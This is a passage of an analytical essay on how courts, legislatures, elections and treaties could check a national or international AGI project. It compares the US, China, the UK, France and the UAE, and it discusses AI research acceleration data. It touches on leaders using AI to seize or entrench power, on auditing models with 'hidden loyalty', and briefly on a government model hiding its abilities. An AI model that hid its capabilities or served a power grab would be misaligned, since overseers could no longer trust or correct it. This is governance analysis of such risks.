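In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, including Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten. That left one member, and the board needs three to take official action. In May Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals of LeBlanc and Felten were illegal. He reasoned that Congress must have meant to protect members from dismissal even though the law did not say so. An appeals court suspended his order in July.

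In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without accusing him of misconduct. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction. That may be true of a department carrying out a policy, but a safety regulator sometimes has to call for a halt when everyone else wants to continue.

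### What an AGI oversight board could still do

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes an oversight board for such a project. After *Slaughter*, its members' protection from dismissal would depend on the board's powers. If the board could halt training or order changes to a model, judges would probably say that it exercised executive power and that the president could therefore dismiss its members at will.

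Congress could probably protect a board that only investigated and reported to it. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. One example is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss. An AI audit office on this model could tell Congress that a project was hiding test results. But it could not order the project to stop, and officials might refuse to show it classified records, as intelligence agencies have often done with the GAO. In terms of Bovens's three parts of accountability, Congress can therefore protect the people who supply information more easily than those who impose consequences.

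A voting rule might give a board some power even if the president could dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. When the privacy board lost its quorum, the surveillance it monitored could continue. For an AGI project, Congress could instead forbid any training run above a certain size unless five of seven board members approved it. A president who dismissed three members would leave too few to approve such runs until the Senate confirmed replacements.

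The president might argue that Congress cannot make him ask his own subordinates for permission, especially if the project were military. Chief Justice Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a president subject to the "control and co-operation of others" would no longer lead a united executive. A compliant Senate could also confirm loyal replacements quickly. The rule would still discourage dismissals and make them visible, although in a real emergency it could delay work the country needed.

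Other designs also rely on the president. The commission in Sanders's wealth fund bill would cast the government's votes in AI companies, so its seven members would probably be as easy to dismiss as Slaughter. Sanders has also proposed a cabinet department for AI. Congress is unlikely to pass that plan, and even if it did, the department's head would have no protection, because the president can dismiss cabinet secretaries at will. A department could employ many more experts than a small board and might supervise private companies well, but its head would be badly placed to report a president's own misuse of AI.

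The Super Intelligence Force is even closer to the White House. In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it. Its four leaders report to the president and his chief of staff. This makes sense for coordinating policy, because they can quickly bring a technical problem to the person able to fix it. But it would not restrain the president if his own conduct were the problem. Clayton also supervises the intelligence agencies, which might be among the first to use a powerful new model, so he could have to judge the conduct of his own agencies.

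The oversight team that Harris and Harris want inside a national project would have the same problem. Constant contact with researchers would help it learn bad news early, but the president could replace the team before anyone else heard its findings unless some of them also went to people outside the executive.

### The removal of José Bustani

No single president can dismiss the head of an international body, but a powerful member state can sometimes persuade the others to do it. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects factories and oversees the destruction of weapons stocks. In 2000 its members unanimously re-elected him, a year early, for a term due to end in 2005.

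The United States began pressing for Bustani's removal in early 2002. It accused him of mismanaging the organisation's money and staff and of acting without consulting members. He said the real reason was his attempt to persuade Iraq to join the treaty, which could have brought inspectors into the country while the Bush administration was preparing the case for war. John Bolton, the American official who led the effort, denied this. The organisation did have serious financial trouble, but the United States supplied more than a fifth of its budget and could make that trouble worse by withholding money.

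In March 2002 an American motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the organisation's executive council. The United States then called a special conference of all the members, which voted on 22 April to remove him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Removal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count, so the governments that abstained did nothing to block it. The 48 countries made up 87% of those voting for or against, but slightly less than half of those taking part and only about a third of the membership.

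Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled his dismissal unlawful, finding that the organisation had relied on vague accusations and denied him a fair procedure. The tribunal also said that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if those who appointed them could dismiss them at will. It awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 for harm to his reputation and feelings, but did not reinstate him. By then a successor had been running the organisation for a year, and the invasion of Iraq had already taken place.

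International law thus gave Bustani a clearer principle to invoke against his dismissal than American law now gives most commissioners. But it gave him no way to keep working while he contested the dismissal, whereas Cook kept her job during her lawsuit. Removing Bustani also took more effort than removing Slaughter, since Washington had to campaign for months and win over dozens of governments, and Bustani could defend himself before them in public.

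Other member states have sometimes protected an official whom the United States wanted to replace. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council in March 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The Bush administration later opposed giving him a third term, but too few other members supported its position, and the agency reappointed him in 2005.

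A treaty for an AGI project could make a dismissal like Bustani's less likely. It could list the grounds for dismissing the director, require the consent of two-thirds of all members so that abstentions would count against dismissal, and keep the director in office until a tribunal had ruled. Under Forethought's design, the treaty would also have to classify dismissal as a major decision, because the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could pass an ordinary decision alone. Even then, a member that supplied most of the money or computers might threaten to withdraw them unless the others found grounds to replace the director.

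## Whether elections and legislation can keep pace with AI

New laws could let judges see secret records, make emergency powers expire and protect at least some overseers from dismissal. Congress would have to pass them before an AGI project changed the balance of power, and voters would first have to elect members willing to do so. That can take a long time. For example, members elected in the US midterms of 3 November 2026 do not take office until January 2027, and they can only begin passing laws then.

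### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, as CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) confirmed two weeks later. On 11 November they led the House by 254 seats to 168 with 13 races undecided, according to Arab News' *Democrat Colom wins Mississippi Senate seat*. They should therefore finish with between 254 and 267 House seats.

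AI worried many voters but seems to have decided few votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). NPR attributes the election result mainly to the cost of living and perceived corruption. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. He gives no figures, but a poll about people's main reason for voting could easily miss their fourth or fifth.

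Voters were much clearer about data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building them in their own communities. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But many of these voters worried about electricity bills and water. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said people felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". These local votes give Congress little guidance on who should command an AGI.

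### From an election to a binding law

The new members' terms begin on 3 January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. This applies to Sanders's wealth fund bill, the House bill on remote access to AI (unless the Senate acts first) and two bills that senators introduced in September 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue over defective AI products. Both ideas were still proposals in November 2026, when the campaigner Nick Penniman called for product-liability rules and an agency able to test AI before deployment.

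These bills are mostly about companies. If the Department of Energy also ran a national AGI project, as Harris and Harris think likely, a testing programme there would leave the department judging its own work.

Democrats can do some things alone in the new Congress, but they cannot pass a law over Trump's objection.

| Action | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
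| Issue a subpoena or reject a nominee | Majority of the committee or the Senate | None |
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 23 to 36 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But Trump has already promised to become "Mr. Veto", and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Wiblin expects that a bill able to win that much support at today's level of concern would be too weak to be much use.

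Attaching AI rules to a bill that the government needs, such as the annual defence bill, would make them harder to veto. Congress overrode a Trump veto only once in his first term, in January 2021, to pass a defence bill. Wiblin suggests using such bills to fund the federal centre that he expects to regulate AI.

Popular bills can also be slow. The Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, took 11 months to become law and nearly two years to take full effect. Senators introduced it in June 2024 and the Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. The sponsors reintroduced it, the House approved it by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Websites then had a year to set up a process for removing the images.

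Congress can act within days in a crisis, but it tends to give the president more power. In August 1964 it authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Vietnam five days after a clash in the Gulf of Tonkin. It did not pass the War Powers Resolution, which limits a president's use of force without congressional approval, until November 1973, and had to override Nixon's veto. Wiblin thinks overcoming a veto may require another AI accident at least as shocking as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and wants people to draft good legislation beforehand. Those drafts would need to include one that limits the executive, because officials would probably have their own draft ready.

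### What Congress can do without a signature

From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's approval. Wiblin proposes that they ask AI companies, under oath, which models they are training, how much computing power they are using and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. This could give Congress information within weeks.

Nationalising an AI company could make it harder for Congress to question the people running it. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a company, but not against a federal official who refuses in an official capacity. Congress can hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, about Trump's attempts to control the Russia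 investigation. McGahn did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

The Senate can also refuse to confirm the people chosen to lead a project, although a president can often install an acting official for months. The House could impeach the president by a simple majority, but removing him takes two-thirds of the Senate, the same fraction needed to override a veto. Refusing to fund the project is the strongest power Democrats can use alone, because the president cannot veto a bill Congress has not passed.

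### How far AI could advance in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving, described in its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimated how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3 model, it was about 110 minutes.

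The paper found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, notes that METR had earlier suggested a doubling time of three to five months for recent models. The post predicted that the faster pace would be temporary, because companies could not keep rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

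If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 196 days, a two-year electoral cycle allows about 3.7 doublings, so the length would grow about 13-fold.

| Delay | Doubling every 196 days | Every four months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election to new Congress (61 days) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Passing the Take It Down Act (11 months) | 3 times | 7 times | 14 times |
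| One electoral cycle (2 years) | 13 times | 64 times | 295 times |
| Getting McGahn's testimony (25 months) | 15 times | 82 times | 415 times |

The choice of doubling time makes a large difference over two years, and recent data can't settle which is right. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level. When a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to show where its limit is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

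Task length is also a poor measure of political power. Being able to do a month of programming does not enable an AI to arrest a senator, and coup plotters would take a serious risk by relying on an agent that fails half the time. A government also needs time to buy AI systems and give them authority over anything important. But a small improvement could be decisive if it let a president replace the last group of officials willing to refuse an order. Laws that name particular tests might be useless within a year, but a rule that no one person may change whose orders an AI obeys would still make sense after a 300-fold increase.

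### Whether progress will speed itself up

The table assumes a constant doubling time, but in an intelligence explosion each doubling would be quicker than the last. If the first took four months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the second would take 3.2 months and the third about 2.6. Mathematically, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 20 months, which is less than one term of Congress, though physical limits would end the acceleration long before then. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, only about four would fit into two years.

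Two days after the midterms, METR published evidence that AI research may have begun to accelerate in this way. It had spent 11 weeks examining data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on an index of test scores at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It tentatively estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, mainly to assist human researchers.

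Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks AI may fully automate AI research in less than a year, though he says the estimates could be wrong. If they are right, the legislators elected in November may be the last who can write rules before AI research is fully automated.

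Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI. METR's findings persuaded him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. The second is less certain because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could limit what extra labour achieves. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely but still "far from inevitable".

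The evidence for the acceleration has several weaknesses. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The tests favour tasks that are easy to check. METR foresaw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

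Figures from real work suggest slower progress than METR's task lengths do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore very roughly two to four hours, far below METR's figure of 16 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do alone, and that the gap is widening.

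OpenAI's agents were nevertheless improving quickly. In October they succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Some of this gain may come from researchers delegating different tasks, as Infobae noted in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Researchers also credited people with all the main ideas they identified in pretraining GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. But by November, some said they had developed ideas for its successor in conversation with an AI.

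To deal with the uncertainty, a law could take effect only when AI research speeds up by a set amount. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold, and people already disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic said in August that it had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had crossed the early-warning threshold, and Cotra believes Anthropic has since passed the one for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers. A government project could give the same reason and add national security, so the law would have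 to name someone outside the project to decide when the threshold had been crossed.

### Staggered elections among member states

An international AGI board would have no electorate of its own. Its members would answer to governments that face voters at different times. Of the nine founding countries in Forethought's design, Australia and New Zealand vote at least every three years, Britain and South Korea choose a government or president about every five, and the other five countries normally do so every four. Together, they hold a national election about every five months, not counting early ones.

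The board would therefore hear from some country's voters more often than Congress does, but each election would change only one government. If all nine governments supported a dangerous policy, four would have to change their minds to block a major decision. Even if every election brought in an opponent, that would take about a year and a half, so frequent elections would not make the board much quicker to correct than Congress.

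The staggering protects the board better against a sudden swing towards authoritarian leaders, because no single election can replace it. This protection weakens when voters in many countries shift in the same direction. In 2024, governing parties lost ground in Britain, Japan and the United States within five months.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes under this design, which would give American voters unusual influence, but only through presidential elections. The president would instruct the American delegate, so the Democratic victory in 2026 would have left the American vote unchanged until at least January 2029. Congress could still hold hearings or refuse to pay.

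Changing the treaty would be slower still if every member had to ratify each amendment. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved two amendments to its statute in 1999 that had not taken effect 25 years later. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals already listed, and the new limits bind every member six months after notice goes out, without fresh ratification. An AGI treaty could let its board update technical limits in this way, though six months might still be too slow, and the treaty would need a rule to stop the board from loosening limits as easily as it tightens them.

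### AI for legislators

Congress might work faster with its own AI. An assistant could compare thousands of pages of a project's records overnight, flag a missing test result and draft questions for a hearing the next morning. The House announced in September 2025 that it would give thousands of staff Microsoft's Copilot, but that is an office assistant, not a tool for auditing a secret laboratory. Congress once had experts for this kind of work in its Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding the office in 1995.

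AI would do less to shorten the main delays. Difficulty with drafting did not cause the Take It Down Act's 11-month delay, and AI cannot provide the votes of the 11 missing Republican senators. Congress would also need clearance for its AI to read classified records, which the executive could refuse.

The AI available to Congress might also be weaker than the project's. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's finding that Anthropic had three unreleased models better than anything the public had seen. Congress could require the project to give auditors the strongest model it uses. That would close the gap in ability, but the auditors would still need a model from another developer in case the project's model had a hidden loyalty.

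### A fast power to cut computing money

Congress could also make a project's spending easier to stop by providing the money for computing in 90-day instalments, each of which would need a new vote. The project would then stop if either chamber refused, whereas cancelling a year's money over a veto takes two-thirds of both. Since *Chadha*, Congress cannot give one chamber or a committee a binding power to cancel money that a law has already provided. At the fastest doubling time in the table, task length would grow about 17-fold during an annual budget but only double during one instalment.

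This is the opposite of the no-year funding that Harris and Harris want. They object to annual budget fights, and the same problem would arise four times a year. A party could threaten to stop the project to win an unrelated tax dispute, and a sudden halt could be dangerous if the armed forces already depended on the system. Congress could reduce that danger by continuing to fund security and basic operation while withholding money for new training runs.

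A president might also find the money elsewhere. In October 2025, after Congress failed to agree on a budget and the government shut down, the Trump administration paid the armed forces partly with unspent research funds. To prevent this, Congress would have to forbid such transfers, along with unpaid use of private companies' data centres, and then rely on courts or officials to enforce the ban. In an international project, partner governments that hosted some of the computers could switch off their share without waiting for legislation or enforcement.

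## How the checks differ between the United States, China and other states

A judge in San Francisco blocked the Pentagon's orders against Anthropic within 27 days, and Congress can refuse to fund an AI project. Neither check would restrain a Chinese AGI project, which would face only Chinese institutions. How much protection national checks provide therefore depends on which country builds AGI first.

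The table compares five states by their restraints on a leader who has a powerful AI. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) represents the Gulf monarchies because it has invested most visibly in AI.

| Question | United States | China | United Kingdom | France | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the leader? | Voters every four years; Congress by impeachment | In practice, only other senior Party figures | Voters, the House of Commons or the prime minister's own party | Voters every five years; Parliament by two-thirds for grave misconduct | In practice, only the ruling families |
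| Can courts void a security decision? | Yes, though they often defer | No | Yes, unless an Act of Parliament authorises it | Yes, except in some diplomatic and military matters | Not in practice |
| Does the legislature control money? | Yes | On paper; it has never rejected a budget | Yes, but the government usually has a majority | Partly; a government can force a budget through if it survives a no-confidence vote | No; it only advises |
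| May the press publish secrets? | Usually, though leakers risk prison | No | At the risk of prosecution or a court order | At the risk of prosecution | No |
| Does the military answer to more than one institution? | Yes; the president commands, Congress pays and makes the rules | No; it answers to the Party | Partly; ministers command, Parliament renews the law governing the forces | Partly; the president commands, Parliament must approve operations abroad lasting over four months | No; it answers to the president |

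### Courts, legislature and army in China

China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in developing AGI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model of the time, despite American limits on chip exports. China could develop AGI first, but this is not the most likely outcome because Chinese companies still have less computing power than American ones.

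In China, the Communist Party settles the important decisions before the full legislature, the National People's Congress, meets for a week or two each year. The Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies, with the formal power to appoint and remove the president and approve the budget. In March 2018 they voted 2,958 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to abolish the limit of two consecutive presidential terms. Xi Jinping began his third term as president in 2023.

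The presidency is the weakest of Xi's three main posts. He governs mostly as the Party's general secretary and as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and neither post had a term limit. But until China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, officials knew by what date they could expect a new leader.

Deputies in China's National People's Congress have occasionally resisted government proposals. In 1992 about a third of them did not vote for the Three Gorges Dam. In April 1999 the Standing Committee, a smaller body that legislates between the annual sessions, rejected a fuel tax by a single vote, though it passed the bill six months later. Both disputes were about economic policy under earlier leaders, and neither challenged the Party's control of the army or police.

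Chinese courts are even less able to restrain the leadership. Party committees supervise the judges, and in January 2017 the head of the Supreme People's Court, Zhou Qiang, urged them to resist "judicial independence" as a mistaken Western idea. Citizens can sue government agencies under a 1989 law and sometimes win cases about land or fines, but the law excludes acts of state such as national defence. A Chinese AI company that refused the army's terms, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, would probably find no court willing to hear its case. A 2017 law requires companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services, so a private laboratory would not be an independent centre of power.

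China's secrecy rules make it dangerous to report abuse. The country revised its state secrets law in February 2024, with effect from May. The revision added Party leadership to the law and restricted foreign travel by people who have recently handled secrets. It also made agencies protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if they leaked. A safety tester who told a newspaper that a government model was hiding its abilities could therefore face punishment even if nobody had classified her results. Punishments were severe before the revision too. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced Gao Yu, a 71-year-old journalist, to seven years in prison for leaking a Party document that warned against constitutional democracy and a free press.

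China's army belongs to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping, not the defence minister, commands it through the Central Military Commission. By the end of January 2026, five of the six officers who had joined him on the commission in 2022 had lost their posts or come under investigation, including the senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia. It's hard to tell from outside whether this shows Xi's strength, since he could remove anyone, or his weakness, since he had chosen these men himself and no longer trusted them.

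### What still constrains Xi Jinping

Chinese officials do obstruct one another. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of large energy projects, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg described how ministries and provinces often had equal rank, so neither could give the other orders and they had to bargain. Scholars call this system "fragmented authoritarianism".

An AGI project in China could be hard to coordinate, because it would need chips, land and electricity from different ministries, companies and provinces. Local governments account for about 85% of China's public spending and compete for fashionable industries. In July 2025 Xi publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests that he cannot fully control their investment.

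This bargaining mostly affects how quickly and how well a project gets built, and does much less to restrain how the leader uses the result. For example, a governor may fight for a data centre in his province without objecting to its use in tracking dissidents.

Public anger can also influence the Chinese government. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Urumqi, people in several cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and the government lifted most restrictions within two weeks. The protests were not the only reason, since the virus was already spreading and the lockdowns were expensive. Public anger would probably be a weaker check on a secret AI, because few people would know what it was doing, whereas everybody under lockdown knew about the policy.

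The greatest threat to a Chinese leader comes from his colleagues, and scholars disagree about how far they bind Xi:

- Cheng Li, in *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016), argued that collective leadership had survived. He saw two coalitions within the Party that shared out the top posts and kept each other in check.
- Susan Shirk, in *Overreach* (2022), thinks that Xi has largely escaped such limits, and that officials now compete to show loyalty and avoid giving him bad news. She also found that collective leadership had worked badly before him, because each powerful agency pursued its own expansion.
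- Joseph Torigian, in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), doubts that the Party ever had firm rules for choosing leaders. He studied the power struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao, and concluded that prestige, damaging information about rivals, and control of soldiers and police decided them.

Li's argument does not fit the outcome of the Party congress of October 2022, when Xi filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven-member top leadership group, with his allies. Yet senior Party figures have removed general secretaries before, forcing out Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989 with the backing of Deng Xiaoping, who controlled the army. But Xi now holds both the top Party post and command of the army, and no living elder has Deng's authority.

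Research on other dictatorships also suggests that the main danger to a dictator comes from his colleagues. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders overthrew 205 of them. A dictator has reason to keep his generals and security chiefs reasonably content, because they could arrest him.

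AGI might therefore change China more than the United States. American courts, voters and legislators would still have some chance to act before a president used AI to replace the people who enforce their decisions. In China, Xi is restrained mostly by the people he relies on to govern. If AI guarded him, watched his colleagues and ran the ministries, those people would lose their means of removing him, and he would have less reason to bargain with them.

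### Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates

Britain has many leading AI researchers, but it would struggle to build AGI alone. Google DeepMind, its best-known laboratory, is based in London but has an American owner. A British government could try to take control of DeepMind, but much of the computing power the laboratory uses is abroad.

A British prime minister is easier to remove than an American president. Conservative members of Parliament forced out Boris Johnson and Liz Truss in 2022 without a general election. British courts are weaker than American ones because they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. In December 2004 the country's highest court ruled that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial violated their human rights, but the law stayed in force until Parliament replaced it in March 2005.

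British ministers kept the atomic bomb secret without help from the courts, but courts can also help a government keep secrets. From September 2023 to July 2025, a court order barred newspapers from reporting that the Ministry of Defence had leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to come to Britain, or that the order existed. The government meanwhile set up a secret resettlement scheme without telling Parliament's intelligence committee.

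France has a better claim to having an independent developer, the Paris company Mistral, and it has plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres. But investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion in September 2025, and OpenAI's later offer of shares to the US government implied that OpenAI was worth more than 50 times as much.

French presidents are hard to remove, but courts sometimes rule against them. In October 1962 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, abolished a special military court that Charles de Gaulle had set up. A man whom the military court had sentenced to death had brought the case. However, the Council will not review some decisions about diplomacy and defence, and the constitution lets a president take sweeping emergency powers. De Gaulle used them for five months in 1961 after four generals attempted a coup in Algeria. The coup collapsed within days, partly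 because conscripts refused to follow the generals, whereas robot soldiers might have obeyed.

The UAE has money and energy but depends on foreign technology. In May 2025 it announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, in partnership with American companies. The advanced chips need American export licences, and in November 2025 the US government approved sales equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to the Emirati company G42. The UAE could become a major host for AI, but it is unlikely to overtake the United States while the US government can cut off its chip supply.

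The United Arab Emirates has very weak domestic checks. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, who has always been the ruler of Abu Dhabi. Half the members of the country's advisory council are appointed, and a selected group of citizens elects the rest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, is national security adviser and also chairs G42, so the official who would use a powerful AI for security also supervises the company that might supply it. The other emirates' rulers could object, but they have little leverage because Abu Dhabi has most of the oil. The strongest check on the UAE may come from its foreign supplier.

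### What the V-Dem scores measure

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tries to measure such differences. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. Part of the score reflects free elections and the freedoms of speech and association that they depend on. The rest, the "liberal component", reflects civil liberties, the rule of law, and how well courts and the legislature restrain the executive. V-Dem says that five or more experts typically rate each indicator for a country. The latest scores, in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), are for the end of 2025.

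| State | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank among 179 | Liberal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 9 | 0.94 |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 30 | 0.90 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.75 |
| UAE | 0.08 | 155 | 0.26 |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | 0.14 |

V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to somewhere between 0.51 and 0.62 in 2025, which V-Dem calls by far the largest one-year drop since 1789. The score for legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues blame a Republican-controlled Congress that was unlikely to investigate the president even if he broke the law.

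Congress kept its formal powers in 2025, so the incoming Democratic majorities could reverse some of the decline by using them. But the scores show that a check can weaken quickly without any change to the constitution.

Other ratings show a much smaller decline. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* compares V-Dem with two other indices. Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, lowered its US score from 84 to 81 out of 100 (about 4%), and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10 (about 3%). The US score on V-Dem's index fell 24%. The indices measure somewhat different things. For example, the Economist Intelligence Unit includes political participation, which doesn't necessarily fall when Congress stops supervising the president.

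V-Dem's leaders disagree about how to present the results. In a commentary printed with the report, four of its five principal investigators call some of the conclusions overstated and the language inflated. They object mainly to claims about a worldwide decline, noting that scores for 175 of 179 countries did not change significantly in 2025. They stand by the data and call the American fall "the big story".

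A deeper objection is that the experts may be biased. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2023 that more objective measures showed little evidence of a recent global decline in democracy, and that experts might have become more pessimistic. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024) found no such bias in surveys of American political scientists. Most of its authors belong to Bright Line Watch, a group formed in 2017 to monitor threats to American democracy, and they admit that "if there is a problem here, we might be a part of it".

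Political scientist Adam Przeworski prefers a simpler, less subjective test. He told Science News in *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* that democracy is a system in which sitting governments lose elections. The United States passes, since the president's party lost the White House in 2020 and 2024 and both chambers of Congress in 2026. The test is harder to apply to countries like Botswana, which had a free press and regular elections but kept the same party in power for nearly six decades, until 2024. It also doesn't measure whether a president escapes supervision between elections, which matters more for a fast-moving AGI project.

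The evidence that American checks have weakened is therefore stronger than the evidence of how much. Even V-Dem's low estimate puts the United States far above the UAE and China, so it still matters a great deal which country wins the race to AGI. But an ally choosing between an American project and a shared one has more reason to worry about American checks than it had in 2024. The index measures how a state governs its own people, not how it treats foreigners.

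### How the choice depends on who might win

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the chance of an autocracy winning affects the choice between a national and an international project. Suppose that AGI leads to unaccountable rule in 20% of cases if one democracy's project wins, 10% if a joint project of democracies wins, and 80% if an autocracy wins. Suppose also that the joint project is slower, which makes the autocracy 1.5 times as likely to win.

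If the autocracy has a 10% chance of beating a national project, the total risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. Against the joint project, its chance rises to 15%, so the total risk is 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 80% = 20.5%. The table's last column adds a project that includes the leading autocracy, with no race and an invented risk of 35%.

| Autocracy's chance of beating a national project | Risk with national project | Risk with democracies' joint project | Risk with a project including the autocracy |
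|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 20.5% | 35% |
| 20% | 32% | 31% | 35% |
| 40% | 44% | 52% | 35% |

On these figures, the democracies should share control if the autocracy has less than about a 22% chance of winning. Above that, the harm from the delay outweighs the benefit of the extra checks, and a national project is the best of the three options. Above 25%, it is safer to bring the autocracy in. A strong enough fear of a Chinese victory could therefore support an agreement with China, although people who fear one usually argue for a faster American project.

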